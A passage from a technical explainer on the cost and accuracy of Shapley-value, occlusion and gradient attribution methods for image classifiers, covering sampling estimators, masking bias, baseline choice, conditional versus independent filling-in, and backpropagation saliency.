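| 100d orders | 8 years | 73,000 years | 9,100 times |

The time to compute a gradient grows as d, the number of pixels. Sampling time grows as d² for a fixed number of orders and, in the worst case, as d³ for a fixed relative error. A vision transformer compares every patch with every other, so its time per evaluation can grow faster than the number of pixels, but that slows both gradients and sampling. If the larger image had the same number of features, each covering more pixels, gradient time and sampling time would grow at the same rate.

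KernelSHAP's default of 2d + 2,048 evaluations in the SHAP software hardly addresses the problem. For 196 patches, this is 2,440 evaluations, or about 12 per patch. For the pixels of a standard image, it is 102,400, or 2.04 per pixel, and for the larger image it is 2.002 per pixel. The fixed 2,048 evaluations provide most of the averaging when d is small but have almost no effect when each pixel is a feature.

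Two evaluations per pixel is also close to the minimum needed to solve for the scores. A coalition and its complement give the same equation, so 102,400 coalitions drawn in complementary pairs give at most 51,200 different equations for 50,175 unknown scores. That leaves only about 1,000 extra equations to average out the interactions that an additive fit cannot represent. With the same number of evaluations, permutation sampling could cover only two orderings of the pixels.

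Adding evaluations reduces sampling error slowly. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that KernelSHAP's error, like that of permutation sampling, is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. Mayer and Wüthrich also derived a formula for the size of the error, which was already accurate at 256 samples in a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions. But four features have only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so the test hardly resembles attribution on an image.

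### Choosing better orders

Variance reduction replaces independent samples with samples whose errors tend to cancel. The simplest version, antithetic sampling, follows each random order with its reverse. If σ² is the variance of one marginal contribution and ρ the correlation between the two in a pair, the average of n marginal contributions has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+\rho)$$

The more negative the correlation, the greater the gain. In the sheep example, the head contributes 4 when it comes before the body and 6 when it comes after. Reversing an order always switches the two cases, so ρ is −1 and every pair averages to 5, the exact value. The order head–body–grass and its reverse also average to 3.5 for the body and 0.5 for the grass.

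Mayer and Wüthrich proved that averaging over one feature order and its reverse gives exact Shapley values for any value function whose interactions involve at most two features. Each feature in a pair comes first in one of the two orders, so the average splits their interaction equally, as the Shapley value does. The two orders share the empty and full images, so d features take 2d evaluations, or 392 for 196 patches and 100,352 for the pixels of a standard image. If image classifiers had only pairwise interactions, computing exact scores for every pixel would take less than two minutes.

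The gain can disappear with larger interactions. Suppose a majority of 195 patches must be visible before the output changes from 0 to 1. The 98th patch in the order then receives all the credit. That patch is also 98th in the reverse order, so the reverse order yields the same marginal contributions. Here ρ is +1, and antithetic sampling has twice the variance of independent orders for nearly the same amount of computation.

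Stratified sampling would deal with this case because it draws separate samples for every combination of feature and position, and in a threshold game the position alone determines the marginal contribution. However, according to Mitchell and colleagues, the version they used needs at least 2d² samples, which is 76,832 for 196 patches and 5 billion for pixels. They could not run it on their datasets with 90 and 107 features.

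They compared existing methods on six tabular datasets, and antithetic sampling was the most accurate in every experiment. They then tried to improve on it by spreading the orders more evenly. Each order corresponds to a region on the surface of a sphere in d − 1 dimensions, and well-separated points on a sphere are easier to construct than well-separated orders. Their orthogonal method picks directions at right angles to one another, adds the opposite of each, and converts every direction into an order. This extends antithetic sampling from pairs to sets of up to 2(d − 1) related orders. Another method takes its points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random points do.

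On the tabular data, the orthogonal method matched antithetic sampling with small samples and outperformed it on all six datasets with larger ones. The image test used ResNet50 and eight photographs, each divided into 256 tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, with hidden tiles set to black. Each method sampled 100 orderings of the tiles. Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues ran every method with 25 different random seeds and estimated the error from how much the results varied between runs.

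The Sobol method had the lowest estimated error on all eight photographs. The orthogonal method generally had less scatter than independent orders but did not clearly improve on antithetic sampling. One reason may be that a full orthogonal set for 256 tiles has 510 orders, and the test used only 100. The researchers presented the errors as bar charts without numerical values, so readers can rank the methods but cannot tell how many evaluations the Sobol method would save.

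The 25,700 evaluations for each photograph took around 40 seconds on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Generating the Sobol orders added 0.05 seconds. Two more elaborate methods, which chose each new order by comparing it with all the earlier ones, added 3 and 6 seconds. Neither clearly outperformed antithetic sampling. In theory, the error of one of these methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but this advantage did not appear on images.

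Gains should be smaller at high d, because random orders of many features already differ from one another by nearly the same amount, which leaves less room to spread them further. Mitchell and colleagues also calculated the discrepancy of each set of orders, a measure of uneven coverage that bounds the error for any value function of a given smoothness. With 1,000 orders, the best method had a discrepancy of 0.013 for 10 features and 0.023 for 200 features, compared with 0.027 for antithetic sampling in both cases. With 200 features and 100 orders, the improvement was from 0.086 to 0.083.

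### Getting more from each evaluation

Computing a marginal contribution takes two model outputs but updates only one feature's score. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid this by writing each Shapley value as the weighted average output with the feature visible minus the weighted average output with it hidden. Their method, SVARM, alternately draws coalitions from two distributions. It uses each coalition from the first to update the "visible" average of every feature in it, and each coalition from the second to update the "hidden" average of every feature not in it.

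Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that SVARM's variance after T evaluations is of order log d/(T − d), compared with d/T for permutation sampling. This comparison may overstate SVARM's advantage on images because it treats the variance of marginal contributions as fixed while d grows. If the output never falls as features appear, the average variance of marginal contributions is at most 1/d, and the average variance of permutation sampling is then about 1/T, regardless of d. SVARM averages whole outputs, which may vary far more than the small differences between them. Fumagalli and colleagues found SVARM more accurate than permutation sampling on both neural networks they tested, which had 14 and 16 features, and less accurate on all six tree-based models, which had up to 101 features.

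Regression methods also use each output for every feature, and most of them now use paired sampling, which adds the complement of every coalition drawn. Researchers had known for years that pairing helps, and Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. Any value function splits into an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which does not change:

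$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has no effect on Shapley values. If an order is reversed, each feature joins the features that came after it in the original order, and under the even part its marginal contribution changes sign. The two contributions therefore cancel in the average over all orders. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the even and odd parts separately, so errors in the even part no longer affect the scores.

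LeverageSHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter in 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's additive fit but changes which coalitions it samples. A leverage score measures how strongly one data point can influence a regression. For this regression, sampling in proportion to leverage makes every coalition size equally likely, and weights in the fit correct for the changed sampling. With 196 patches, coalitions with exactly one patch visible or hidden make up about 1% of the sample, compared with about 17% under the Shapley kernel. More of the samples go to the many coalitions of intermediate size.

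PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the fit. With paired sampling, terms for pairs of features do not change the scores, because they affect only the even part, so an improvement requires terms for groups of three. The number of parameters then becomes the obstacle. For d features, Pelegrina and colleagues give it as d(d + 1)/2 with interactions up to pairs and d(d² + 5)/6 with interactions up to triples. These formulas give 19,306 and about 1.26 million parameters for 196 patches, and 1.3 billion and 2 × 10^13 for the pixels of a standard image. Determining that many parameters would take at least as many evaluations, unless most could be assumed to be zero.

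OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, makes such a selection. It evaluates paired coalitions, fits decision trees to the outputs, and uses the trees to find the strongest interactions in the odd part. It then computes the scores by regression on the individual features and the selected interactions, with about one term for every ten evaluations. If there are fewer than 10d evaluations, it takes the scores from the trees instead.

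The benchmark explained 30 predictions for each of eight models. The table gives the mean squared error for four of those models, with a budget of about 100 evaluations per feature. The models' outputs have different units, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model | d | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.000013 |
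| Trees, synthetic data | 60 | 5,521 | 0.00014 | 0.000025 | 0.0000062 |
| Trees, health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Trees, crime data | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

At 101 features, the largest number in the benchmark, OddSHAP's squared error is about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so it would need about 230,000 evaluations to match OddSHAP's error at 11,126. On the vision transformer, OddSHAP's squared error is a ninth of permutation sampling's. RegressionMSR, which also fits decision trees and then samples their remaining error to correct them, did slightly better than OddSHAP there.

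The interaction terms account for much of the gain. With 10,000 evaluations and around 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at least six times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on every model, and 62 times smaller on one. Adding too many terms made the scores worse, because the regression began to fit chance patterns in the sample. Paired sampling outperformed unpaired sampling on every model in the benchmark. However, Fumagalli and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed, because pairing halves the number of independent observations.

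### How far the improvements reach

The vision transformer in this benchmark had only 16 features, because Fumagalli and colleagues divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid. They could measure the error only because evaluating all 65,536 coalitions of 16 features takes just over a minute at 1 ms each. Rundel and colleagues tested their adaptive method with at most 101 players. The ResNet50 test used more features than either, with 256 tiles, but a standard image has about 200 times as many pixels.

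Applying OddSHAP to single pixels would be difficult even with fast evaluations. At 100 evaluations per pixel, a standard image would need 5 million evaluations, which would take 84 minutes. The regression would then have about 500,000 terms and 2.5 million rows, a table of more than 10^12 entries. The regression's running time grows with the cube of the budget, and the researchers recommend limiting the number of interactions for large budgets. For 196 patches, the same rule gives about 2,000 terms and 10,000 rows, which is a small calculation. Patches therefore look like a realistic use, although the benchmark did not include them.

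Reducing the number of evaluations by a constant factor also does little to offset their growth with the number of features. Going from 101 features to 50,176 makes each order about 500 times longer and the worst-case number of evaluations about 250,000 times larger. An estimator that needs a twentieth of the evaluations offsets only a small part of either increase.

Some methods avoid this growth by calculating a different quantity. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) score the three colour channels separately in each cell of a 16 by 16 grid, which makes 768 features. They calculate exact Shapley values among the three channels of one cell at a time, leaving the rest of the image intact. Three channels have eight coalitions, so 256 cells take 2,048 evaluations, with no sampling error. A cell's three scores add up to its occlusion score, which is the drop in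 output when that cell alone is hidden. The method can therefore miss redundant evidence, as occlusion does, and its scores need not add up to the output for the whole image. Ma and colleagues prove that no attribution rule can satisfy both sums for every value function.

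## What hiding pixels does to the classifier

Taking more samples reduces random error but doesn't change the value function v. If v(S) poorly measures what the features in S contribute, the attributions will still be inaccurate after a million evaluations, even though their random error is small.

A partly hidden image is unlike most images in the classifier's training data. Painting half of a photograph black removes content, but it also adds black shapes. The classifier's output may depend on both changes, and v(S) measures only their combined effect.

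Suppose that blacking out any part of the sheep photograph lowers the score for "sheep" by an extra 1.5, regardless of what or how much is hidden. Seven of the eight coalitions then lose 1.5, and only the full image keeps its score. The Shapley value splits this 1.5 equally among the three features, so the head rises from 5 to 5.5, the body from 3.5 to 4, and the grass from 0.5 to 1. Half of the grass's score now comes from the mask. Occlusion is affected more, because it adds the full 1.5 to every feature and raises the grass from 1 to 2.5. These scores are exact, so more sampling would not correct them.

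A uniform penalty preserves the ranking of the scores, but a real classifier's response also depends on where the black regions are, so it can change the ranking too.

### Reactions to the mask

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how classifiers react to hidden pixels on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. In one photograph of a flatworm, they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Depending on which patches they removed, ResNet-50 changed its answer to "cliff dwelling", "jigsaw puzzle" or "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares rather resemble.

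Across the whole set, too, blacking out half the patches at random shifted the network's answers towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important-looking patches first. Once they had hidden a quarter of the image, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original class.

RISE hides about half of every image, well beyond that point. But its bias may be smaller, because its cells are larger and have soft edges, and Jain and colleagues found weaker effects with very large patches.

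Filling the hidden patches with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hiding superpixels also caused the bias.

To see what this does to attribution, the researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. Each LIME run used 1,000 altered copies of the image, or about five per patch, so sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement.

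They then hid the top-ranked patches and checked whether the predicted class changed. They compared a random ranking with LIME rankings computed for the same network, for a second copy trained from a different random start, and for a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, hiding patches changed the prediction about equally often with all four rankings. The masks disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches they covered.

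With a vision transformer, one can remove patches without filling in anything. The model converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and can process any number of tokens, so one can drop those of the hidden patches. The transformer then usually kept its answer or chose a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Its own LIME ranking also clearly outperformed the other three. The test removed patches the same way LIME did, which may have favoured that ranking, but ResNet-50 had shown no such difference when its test and LIME also used the same removal method. Transformers were also less sensitive to black patches, though dropping tokens worked better.

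Retraining a convolutional network with half the patches of each training image blacked out greatly reduced the bias and made LIME's rankings distinguishable from random ones. Training a ResNet-50 took around 20 hours on four GPUs. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so an attribution for the retrained network may not hold for the original.

Some reactions to partly hidden images vanish once the image is complete. In *DECAF*, You (2026) audited 72 classifiers using pairs of images with the same object on different backgrounds. The audit revealed both images in matching steps and recorded the difference between the two outputs at each step. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total size of these differences by nearly 80%. The part that agreed in direction with the final difference, when both images were complete, barely changed, while the part from pairs with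 almost no final difference grew more than fourfold. The audit does not establish why, but possible causes include unrealistic inputs and uncertainty near the boundary between two classes.

### How the baseline changes the score

Attributions depend on the baseline even if the classifier does not react to masks. An invented classifier for "crow" computes its score as ten times the brightness of the sky minus ten times the brightness of the bird, where brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one photograph the bird has brightness 0 and the sky 0.8, so the score is 8. This classifier is additive, so a single order of the regions gives the exact Shapley values.

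| Baseline | Hidden bird becomes | Hidden sky becomes | Baseline score | Bird's attribution | Sky's attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dataset mean | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Blurred copy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 8 |

Completeness holds in every row, but the bird's attribution ranges from 0 to 10. With a black baseline, hiding the bird leaves the photograph unchanged, so its marginal contribution is zero in every coalition. This happens even though the score depends directly on how dark the bird is. With a white baseline, the sky gets a negative attribution because a white sky would have given a higher score than the real sky did.

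All of these rows are correct, because each compares the photograph with a different alternative. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat the freedom to choose this baseline as useful. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know which changeable facts led to the refusal, so the baseline can keep the applicant's real age and alter only the rest. The right baseline for a photograph is less clear. If none stands out, they suggest averaging the attributions over many baselines, although this multiplies the number of evaluations.

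The blurred baseline also fails to remove all of the image's content. Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the class of fully blurred photographs by eye. In the table, the blurred copy already scores 1, leaving only 7 to divide between the bird and the sky. The choice of baseline also affects integrated gradients, a gradient method that starts from a baseline image, usually black.

### Information in the shape of the mask

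Covering only the crow with grey removes the bird's pixels but leaves a bird-shaped region darker than the sky, and the score is still 3. A real classifier may still identify the class from such an outline. Its output then falls less than it would if all evidence of the bird were gone, and the bird gets too little credit.

Masked superpixels are especially likely to reveal an object's outline because they follow its edges. Square patches reveal less of the outline but add straight edges of their own, which can push a convolutional network towards predicting "crossword puzzle". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that overwriting pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and that a random pattern of removal may even add some. A leaked outline makes a feature look less important and a disruptive mask makes it look more important,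 but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

The leak also affects tests that remove the top-ranked pixels, because removing the pixels that an accurate map ranks highest leaves a crow-shaped hole. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplements the usual insertion and deletion tests with ROAD, a removal test that fills in pixels in a way designed to reduce the leak.

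Leakage can still occur after retraining on masked images if the masks contain information about the class. Jain and colleagues avoided this by choosing the patches at random. If their masks had traced the objects, the retrained network could have learned to classify the outlines.

### Independent and conditional filling-in

When the value function averages over replacements from real images instead of using a fixed colour, researchers disagree about whether the replacements should fit the part of the image that is still visible. If X is a random image from the data, x is the image to explain, and S̄ is the set of hidden features, the two options are

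$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The independent version fills the hidden pixels with content from any image, regardless of what is visible. It measures how the classifier's output changes when those pixels are replaced. A fixed baseline is a special case that always uses the same fill. The conditional version averages only over images that match the visible pixels, so it measures the output one should expect from knowing those pixels alone.

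Suppose a classifier returns 1 if the centre of a photograph contains a sheep and 0 otherwise, and ignores the background completely. Half the photographs in the data have a grassy background. Sheep appear in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. For a photograph of a sheep on grass, the two value functions are:

| Visible features | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
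| grass | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| sheep | 1 | 1 |
| sheep, grass | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the sheep** | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Shapley value of the grass** | 0 | 0.15 |

The conditional version credits the grass, which the classifier never uses, because grass makes a sheep more likely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a serious defect. They fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten measurements. Conditional attribution still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

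Supporters of the conditional version reply that indirect influence may be what the auditor needs to find. A lender's model might ignore race but use a postcode closely related to it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe both arguments in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and call the choice a catch-22 because each option creates problems that the other avoids.

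The independent version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature independently breaks that rule, so the score depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. In an image, independent replacement can put a sheep's head on a patch of motorway. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that a mix of black and original pixels is also unrealistic. The defence is that these outputs still come from the model under study, whereas conditional scores also depend on a second model that estimates which images are likely.

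Conditional filling-in can also miss features, even ones the classifier depends on heavily. If a sheep's eye is hidden but the rest of the face is visible, any realistic replacement will include an eye. The output barely changes, so the eye gets little credit in that coalition, and part of its credit goes to the features that predict it.

Conditional scores also depend on how one divides the image. Suppose the head adds 4 to the expected output when it is shown first and nothing when it is shown after the fleece, while the fleece adds 6 when shown first and 2 after the head. Their Shapley values are 2 and 4. Now add a second fleece patch that always matches the first exactly, so that seeing either one reveals the other. The head's value falls to 1.33, and the two fleece patches get 2.33 each, or 4.67 together. Kumar and colleagues prove that a redundant feature can shift credit in this way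 even if the model's output stays the same on every realistic input. Neighbouring parts of an image often predict one another well, though they are rarely identical, so a finer grid could shift credit towards large uniform areas.

### What conditional filling-in costs on images

Conditional averages are difficult to compute for images. The most direct approach is to average over training images that match the visible features, but the exact pixel values of a 16 by 16 patch will almost never occur in a second photograph. Once one patch is visible, the only match is the image itself (if it is in the data), and the average equals the classifier's output for the full image. The first patch in any order then receives all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature must therefore get the same score, which for 196 patches is 1/196 of the total. Accepting approximate matches avoids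 this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

A second approach uses a generative model to draw plausible content for the hidden region. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that this takes around 10 to 100 evaluations per coalition instead of one. For 100 orders of 196 patches, the total rises from 19,700 evaluations to between 197,000 and 1.97 million. At 1 ms each, that is 3 to 33 minutes, not counting the time to generate the images. The generated content may also be wrong. When Yeh and colleagues tested one such model on small photographs, it changed parts of the image that should have stayed fixed, including the colour of a bird and a dog's right ear.

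The third approach trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the classifier's output from a masked image. Each coalition then takes one evaluation, but the training has to cover masked versions of every image. Yeh and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 classifier on 50 ImageNet classes, and it took 2,976 seconds. They proved that a surrogate that perfectly fits its training data reproduces the exact-match average. It therefore gives every patch the same score when matches are unique. Restricting the surrogate's flexibility may prevent this, but its predictions then depend on the restriction.

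### Weighting by plausibility

Yeh and colleagues proposed a compromise called the joint baseline. It fills hidden features with a fixed baseline x′ and multiplies the classifier's output by the estimated probability density p of the resulting image:

$$v_{\text{joint}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

An implausible image has a low density, so the classifier's output on it gets little weight. To estimate the density, the researchers trained a network to distinguish real images from artificially masked ones. If the network gives an image probability q of being real, the density is proportional to q/(1 − q). Training took 74 seconds on the same 50 classes, about a fortieth of the time the surrogate needed. Attribution took around 1,800 seconds per image with either method, using ten orders.

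The joint baseline's scores, however, add up to the change in f × p, not the change in the class score. A patch can therefore score highly because it makes the image look real, even if the classifier hardly uses it. Yeh and colleagues suggest this may be why their map of an alligator concentrated on the head, while the other methods marked the whole animal.

A deletion test on 50 images gave results consistent with this explanation. The joint baseline had the smallest area under the curve for f × p, the quantity it was designed to explain, at 0.207, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary fixed baseline and 0.348 for the surrogate. For the classifier's output alone, which is what most users want explained, the ordinary baseline had the lowest area at 0.504, compared with 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two.

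The penalty on unrealistic images can also be too strict. If the estimated density were nearly zero for every partly hidden image, v would be close to zero for every coalition except the full one, and all features would again get nearly equal scores.

### Models built to mislead

The difference between masked and ordinary inputs also makes it possible to deceive explanation methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminate on real data but appear harmless when an explanation method tests them. Each model uses a detector to send real inputs to a biased classifier and altered inputs to a harmless one. Because LIME and KernelSHAP test the model with altered inputs, their explanations largely describe the harmless classifier.

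Slack and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets about criminal reoffending, local crime rates and credit. The biased classifiers relied entirely on race or gender, but the explanations generally ranked harmless features as most important. The method should transfer to images, since a detector could easily recognise black squares. Dropping a transformer's tokens would be no safer, because the detector could count the remaining tokens.

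More realistic replacements make the altered inputs harder to detect, but they do not prevent manipulation. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network with a sex-linked bias to predict income from census data. They altered its behaviour on unrealistic inputs while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of the test cases. The importance attributed to sex fell sharply under independent filling-in, by more than half under conditional filling-in, and only slightly under the joint baseline.

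The joint baseline resists this attack because it multiplies the model's output by the input's density, p. If an attacker changes the output by 1 on an input with a density of 0.01, v changes by only 0.01. Conditional averages instead divide by the density of the visible features, so outputs on improbable images can still have a large effect when those features are rare. But the joint baseline's protection depends on an accurate density estimate, and Yeh and colleagues tested the baseline against manipulation only on tabular data. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to defend LIME and SHAP against the same attack, and uses the original results on reoffending as a reference.

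## How gradient saliency scores every pixel in one pass

The simplest gradient methods run the classifier on the intact image, so they avoid the black squares, leaked outlines and implausible fills that distort masked images. However, they measure the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel rather than the pixel's marginal contribution. They compute these derivatives by backpropagation, which also supplies the derivatives for training neural networks.

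### A backward pass with numbers

Suppose a classifier takes a greyscale image of three pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its first layer computes three weighted sums. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps each positive sum and replaces the others with zero. The second layer multiplies the results by three more weights and adds the products to get the class score.

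| Unit | Weighted sum | Value | After ReLU | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| B | −x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | −2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ | −0.4 | 0 | 4 |

The score is 3 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0 = 4.5. The backward pass starts from this score and works towards the pixels.

1. The derivative of the score with respect to each unit's output is that unit's weight in the score: 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C.
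2. A ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. C's input was −0.4, so the derivatives become 3, 2 and 0.
3. Each pixel collects these derivatives, multiplied by its first-layer weights. The results are 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4 for x₁, 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 for x₂, and 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1 for x₃.

As a check, raising x₁ from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the score from 4.50 to 4.54, a change 4 times as large as the change in the pixel.

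The forward and backward passes each use all 12 weights once. A similar network with d pixels and h hidden units has dh + h weights, and each pass again uses every weight once. More pixels make both passes slower, but the ratio of their running times stays the same.

Gradient saliency works backward from the score because carrying derivatives forward from the pixels would take a separate pass for each pixel. In a physics benchmark from *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, the forward method took 2.66 times as long as evaluating the formula itself for 8 variables and 7.69 times as long for 50, while the backward method took about twice as long in both cases.

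*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) sketches a general proof that if computing a network's score takes T operations, computing the score and its full gradient together takes at most C × T, where C is a constant. Any network is a program made of elementary operations such as sums, products and exponentials. Once the forward pass has computed their values, finding the derivatives of each operation takes only a few more steps. For a product uv, for example, the two derivatives are v and u, which are already known. The backward pass handles each link between an operation and one of its arguments exactly once. Since every operation has only a few arguments, the number of links is at most a fixed multiple of the number of operations. C therefore depends on the set of elementary operations, but not on the number of inputs or on how the network connects the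 operations.

Evaluating the model once takes T operations and gives one number, while computing a gradient takes a small multiple of T and gives d numbers, one per pixel. The full table of second derivatives, which would show how pairs of pixels interact under small changes to the image, takes far more computation. It needs on the order of d × T operations, equivalent to roughly 50,000 gradients for a standard image.

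### Memory and access to the weights

A sampling method can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, so it needs information about every layer from the forward pass. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the memory required can grow in proportion to the number of operations.

*Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) reports that training a convolutional network on a batch of 32 images of 240 by 240 pixels took 3.8 GB of memory for activations (the intermediate outputs) and gradients. The network's weights took only 12.5 MB. The 3.8 GB works out to about 119 MB per image, or 2 kB per pixel. At the same rate, one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need about 2.2 GB.

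Attribution should need to store less than training does, because training also requires derivatives with respect to the weights, which depend on the inputs to every layer. The three-pixel example used only the weights and a record of which ReLUs were on. However, a vision transformer multiplies activations by one another, and the derivative of such a product depends on their values.

If the activations don't fit in memory, checkpointing can store only some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) reports a version that nearly halved the number of stored activations in one network while adding less than 1% to the arithmetic. *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017) describes a network whose layers can be run in reverse to recover their inputs. For L layers, activation storage stays constant instead of growing with L, but computation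 rises from 2L to 3L. The network must be built this way from the start, so the method doesn't help explain an existing classifier that lacks this design.

Backpropagation also needs the weights and the sequence of operations, so it does not work on a commercial classifier whose owner keeps them private. A user could estimate derivatives by changing one pixel at a time, but this would take 50,177 queries for a standard image, and rounding in the returned probabilities could hide the effect of a small change.

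### Saliency and input times gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, in which each pixel's weight shows how strongly it affects the score. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximate it near the given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values:

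$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here f is the class score, i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel. A high value means that a small change to the pixel shifts the score noticeably. In the three-pixel example, the saliencies are 4, 9 and 1. The absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score when brightened can rank as high as one that raises it.

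These maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used the most salient pixels to start a colour segmentation and drew a box around the result, although they had trained the network on image labels alone. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, their method got the box or label wrong for 46.4% of test images. The winner, which had used box annotations in training, got 29.9% wrong.

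Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value and keeps the sign:

$$g_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If the baseline x′ is not zero, the first factor becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel moved to the baseline and the slope stayed constant. The slope is constant for the crow classifier described earlier, whose score was ten times the sky's brightness minus ten times the bird's. With a black baseline, input times gradient gives 8 to the sky and 0 to the black bird, matching the Shapley values, while saliency gives 10 to both.

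*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes multiplying the gradient by the pixel values as a filter that may reduce noise but does not depend on the model. This independence is also a drawback, because a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned. Some of the structure visible in the resulting map therefore comes from the photograph.

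### A small change is different from removal

The three-pixel network is small enough that we can compute both the actual effect of blackening each pixel and the exact Shapley values with a black baseline.

| Pixel | Saliency | Input × gradient | Drop when blackened | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 3.2 | −2.5 | 0.95 |
| x₂ | 9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| x₃ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 1.85 |
| Sum | 14 | 4.5 | −2.2 | 4.5 |

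Input times gradient gives x₁ the highest score, yet blackening that pixel raises the class score from 4.5 to 7. The slope of 4 is correct at x₁ = 0.8 but holds only down to 0.6, where unit C switches on and the slope becomes −4. Unit A has also switched off by the time the pixel is black, and the derivative at 0.8 contains no information about either switch.

Input times gradient and the Shapley value both total 4.5 here, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. Input times gradient reaches this total because the network has no biases, the constants that most layers add to their weighted sums. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the score, which implies that the products sum to the score. With biases, input times gradient generally fails completeness. Sarpong and Commey describe a method called FullGrad that restores the total by adding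 the biases' contributions.

### Saturation

A feature can be essential to the output and still have a gradient of zero. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

A hypothetical classifier's output depends only on x, the amount of wool visible in a photograph. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. In a photograph with x = 2, the output is 1, and removing all the wool would lower it to 0, so the wool's Shapley value and occlusion score are both 1. But slightly more or less wool would not change the output, so the derivative is 0, and saliency and input times gradient both give the wool a score of 0.

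Saliency also misses redundant evidence, as occlusion does. If two sheep each supply one unit of wool, both derivatives are zero.

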